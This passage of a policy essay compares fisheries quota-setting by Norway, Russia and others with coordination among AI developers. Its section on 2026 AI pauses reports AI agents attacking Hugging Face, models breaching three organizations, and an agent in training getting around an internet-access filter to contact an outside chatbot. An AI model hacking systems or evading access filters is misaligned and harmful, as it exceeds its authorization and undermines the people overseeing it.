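The expected benefit of the cut is also modest. Even with the catch cut to 552 tonnes, ICES gives the spawning stock only a 50% chance of being above its limit by 2028. Closing the fishery would raise that to 55%. Cod and haddock often end up in the same nets, and ICES advised a 22% larger haddock catch, so boats would find it hard to catch all the haddock they are allowed without exceeding the cod limit.

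### Norway, Russia and Barents Sea cod

Norway and the Soviet Union began managing Barents Sea fish together in the 1970s. Norway and Russia now set aside part of the cod quota for other countries and divide the rest roughly equally. A pre-agreed harvest control rule turns the scientists' estimate of the stock into an advised catch, so the two governments do not have to negotiate a new formula each year.

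This arrangement outlasted most other cooperation between Russia and the West. ICES suspended Russia on 30 March 2022, and Russia formally left in December 2025. Howell, Aune and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Russian Norwegian Arctic Fisheries Working Group (JRN-AFWG) Report 2026*, explain that Russian and Norwegian scientists have since assessed the cod together outside ICES, using the same methods and control rules as before.

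Scientists advised a cod catch of no more than 269,440 tonnes for 2026, and the two governments set the quota at 285,000 tonnes, about 6% higher. Their quota for 2025 had also exceeded the advice. For mackerel, by comparison, the 2026 quotas added up to more than twice the advised catch.

The stock has still declined. For several years fewer young cod than usual have survived, and the spawning stock is now below the precautionary level, though above the limit reference point. The advised catch for 2027 is 312,667 tonnes, the lowest since 2003 apart from the previous two years, according to the Institute of Marine Research's *Slight increase in advice for Northeast Arctic cod* (2026).

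That advice relies on fish that have not yet matured. Based on the current stock alone, the advised catch would be only 272,528 tonnes, but the control rule allows more because the scientists expect the stock to grow. Most of that growth depends on fish born in 2021, and the groups born in 2023 and 2024 are small. Howell and colleagues warn that another quota above the advice could delay the recovery or deepen the decline.

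Despite their good working relationship, the same two countries have done much worse with Greenland halibut, a flatfish in the same waters. For 2025, the scientists advised a catch of 12,431 tonnes, the quota was 19,000, and boats caught about 20,652, or 66% more than the advice. Howell and colleagues blame a history of such excesses for the stock's decline. They have since revised their estimate of the stock upwards, and their advice for 2027 is 19,610 tonnes.

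### The central Bering Sea

The Donut Hole is an area of international water in the central Bering Sea, surrounded by the waters of Russia and the United States. In the 1980s trawlers from several countries fished there for pollock, a relative of cod, and caught about 1.4 million tonnes in 1989. By 1992 they were finding almost none. China, Japan, Poland, Russia, South Korea and the United States stopped fishing the area in 1993 and signed a convention the following year. The convention allows no fishing until the stock reaches 1.67 million tonnes, which has not happened.

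The moratorium has held for over thirty years, and the convention has strong rules, including onboard observers and satellite tracking. But the moratorium began when there was almost nothing left to catch, so the countries gave up very little and did not have to agree on how to divide a valuable catch. The case is better evidence that countries can keep a fishery closed than that they can stop fishing before a collapse.

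### What the cases have in common

| Fishery | Who decides | Agreed shares between countries | Control over outsiders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mackerel | Six coastal states and Russia | No | Weak in international waters | Catches 9% to 127% above the advice since 2018 |
| Barents Sea cod | Norway and Russia | Yes | Strong in their own waters | 2026 quota 6% above the advice |
| Barents Sea Greenland halibut | Norway and Russia | Yes | Strong in their own waters | 2025 catch 66% above the advice |
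| Faroe Plateau cod | One government | Not needed | Strong | 2026 landings about 80% above the advice |
| Central Bering Sea pollock | Six countries | Nothing to divide | Strong, because Russia and the US surround the area | Closed since 1993 |

Agreed shares and a small number of parties probably help, because a country with a settled share does not have to overfish to defend its claim. But having few parties is not enough. The Faroese government could decide alone, as Canada could in 1989, and both allowed far more fishing than scientists advised. In both cases, opposition to cuts came mainly from inside the country.

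Control over outsiders is valuable for a similar reason. Norway and Russia can expect that much of the fish they leave in the water now will be theirs to catch later. NEAFC's members cannot expect this with mackerel, so they have tried to deny Russian boats the fuel and ports they need.

Monitoring matters most once there is an agreement to enforce. In the early 2000s, boats landed large amounts of Barents Sea cod above their quotas, often at European ports. The overfishing fell sharply after NEAFC's members began checking landings with the boats' home countries in 2007. From 2027, the UK will require electronic monitoring on larger boats fishing for mackerel in its waters. That may improve the records, but it won't bring the governments' combined quotas down to the advised catch.

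### The AI pauses of 2026

Two leading AI companies slowed parts of their work in 2026 after their systems broke into other organizations' computers. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part, according to an investigation that METR published in August. OpenAI then put a two-week pause on some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

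Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access on the 20th and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run and announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. It would lift the pause only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

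These companies stopped sooner than Canada did. Canada imposed its northern cod moratorium after the stock had collapsed, while the AI incidents did limited damage and people could still switch the systems off. The pauses are also evidence against Tan's prediction that a serious accident would not slow a race unless governments changed the stakes. But Tan meant something much worse than a hacking incident, and a company may stop to repair its own security while still intending to race.

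The first pauses were also short, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run. Its competitors did not stop when it did. Google announced a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, a few days after OpenAI's second pause.

### Pledges and agreements between AI developers

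A company that stops alone may worry that its rivals will benefit, as the EU did with mackerel. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic weakened this promise in February 2026, so that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy, like the EU's quota, depends on what rivals do.

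In September, Dario Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate its speed, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, though Meta, his company, had delayed a model over safety concerns.

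The inside evaluators, which Fudenberg and Koh also suggest, would be like observers on fishing boats. But observers can only check a limit that already exists, and by early October the companies had not announced a common one.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It covers how each company should supervise itself, so a company could comply fully and still race.

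A few days earlier, the United States and China had announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They planned their next exchange for November. The channel could stop a frightening accident from turning into a conflict, but it does not limit what either country builds. Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### What AI has instead of shares and fishing zones

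A limit on AI might not have to be divided into shares the way a catch limit does. If the danger depends on how capable the most advanced system is, every developer could accept the same ceiling. If it depends on total AI use, developers would have to divide up something like computing power, and they would face the same problem of agreeing on shares as the countries that fish for mackerel.

Even a common ceiling would favour some developers over others. Suppose one company is a year ahead of its rival when both agree to stop at the same level of capability. The rival can use the pause to catch up. If they agreed on a common speed instead, the rival would stay a year behind while the agreement lasted. The leader would therefore prefer the speed limit and the rival would prefer the ceiling, much as the EU prefers to divide mackerel by historical catches and newer fishing countries do not.

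Exclusion would be even harder. A coastal state can board a boat inside its 200-mile zone, but a government has no comparable authority over a developer in another country. The nearest equivalent is control over the advanced chips that large AI systems need, since only a few companies can make them. Withholding chips, like refusing fuel to a Russian trawler, makes it harder to continue, but an excluded country can look for other suppliers or make its own chips. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, no other government can keep it out.

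Norway and Russia are the most encouraging precedent for cooperation between the United States and China, because they kept working together while their wider relations collapsed. But they had agreed on shares, methods and a quota formula long before 2022, so they only had to continue. The United States and China would have to agree on all of these during the race, and each would be asking the other to limit a technology that both also value for its military uses.
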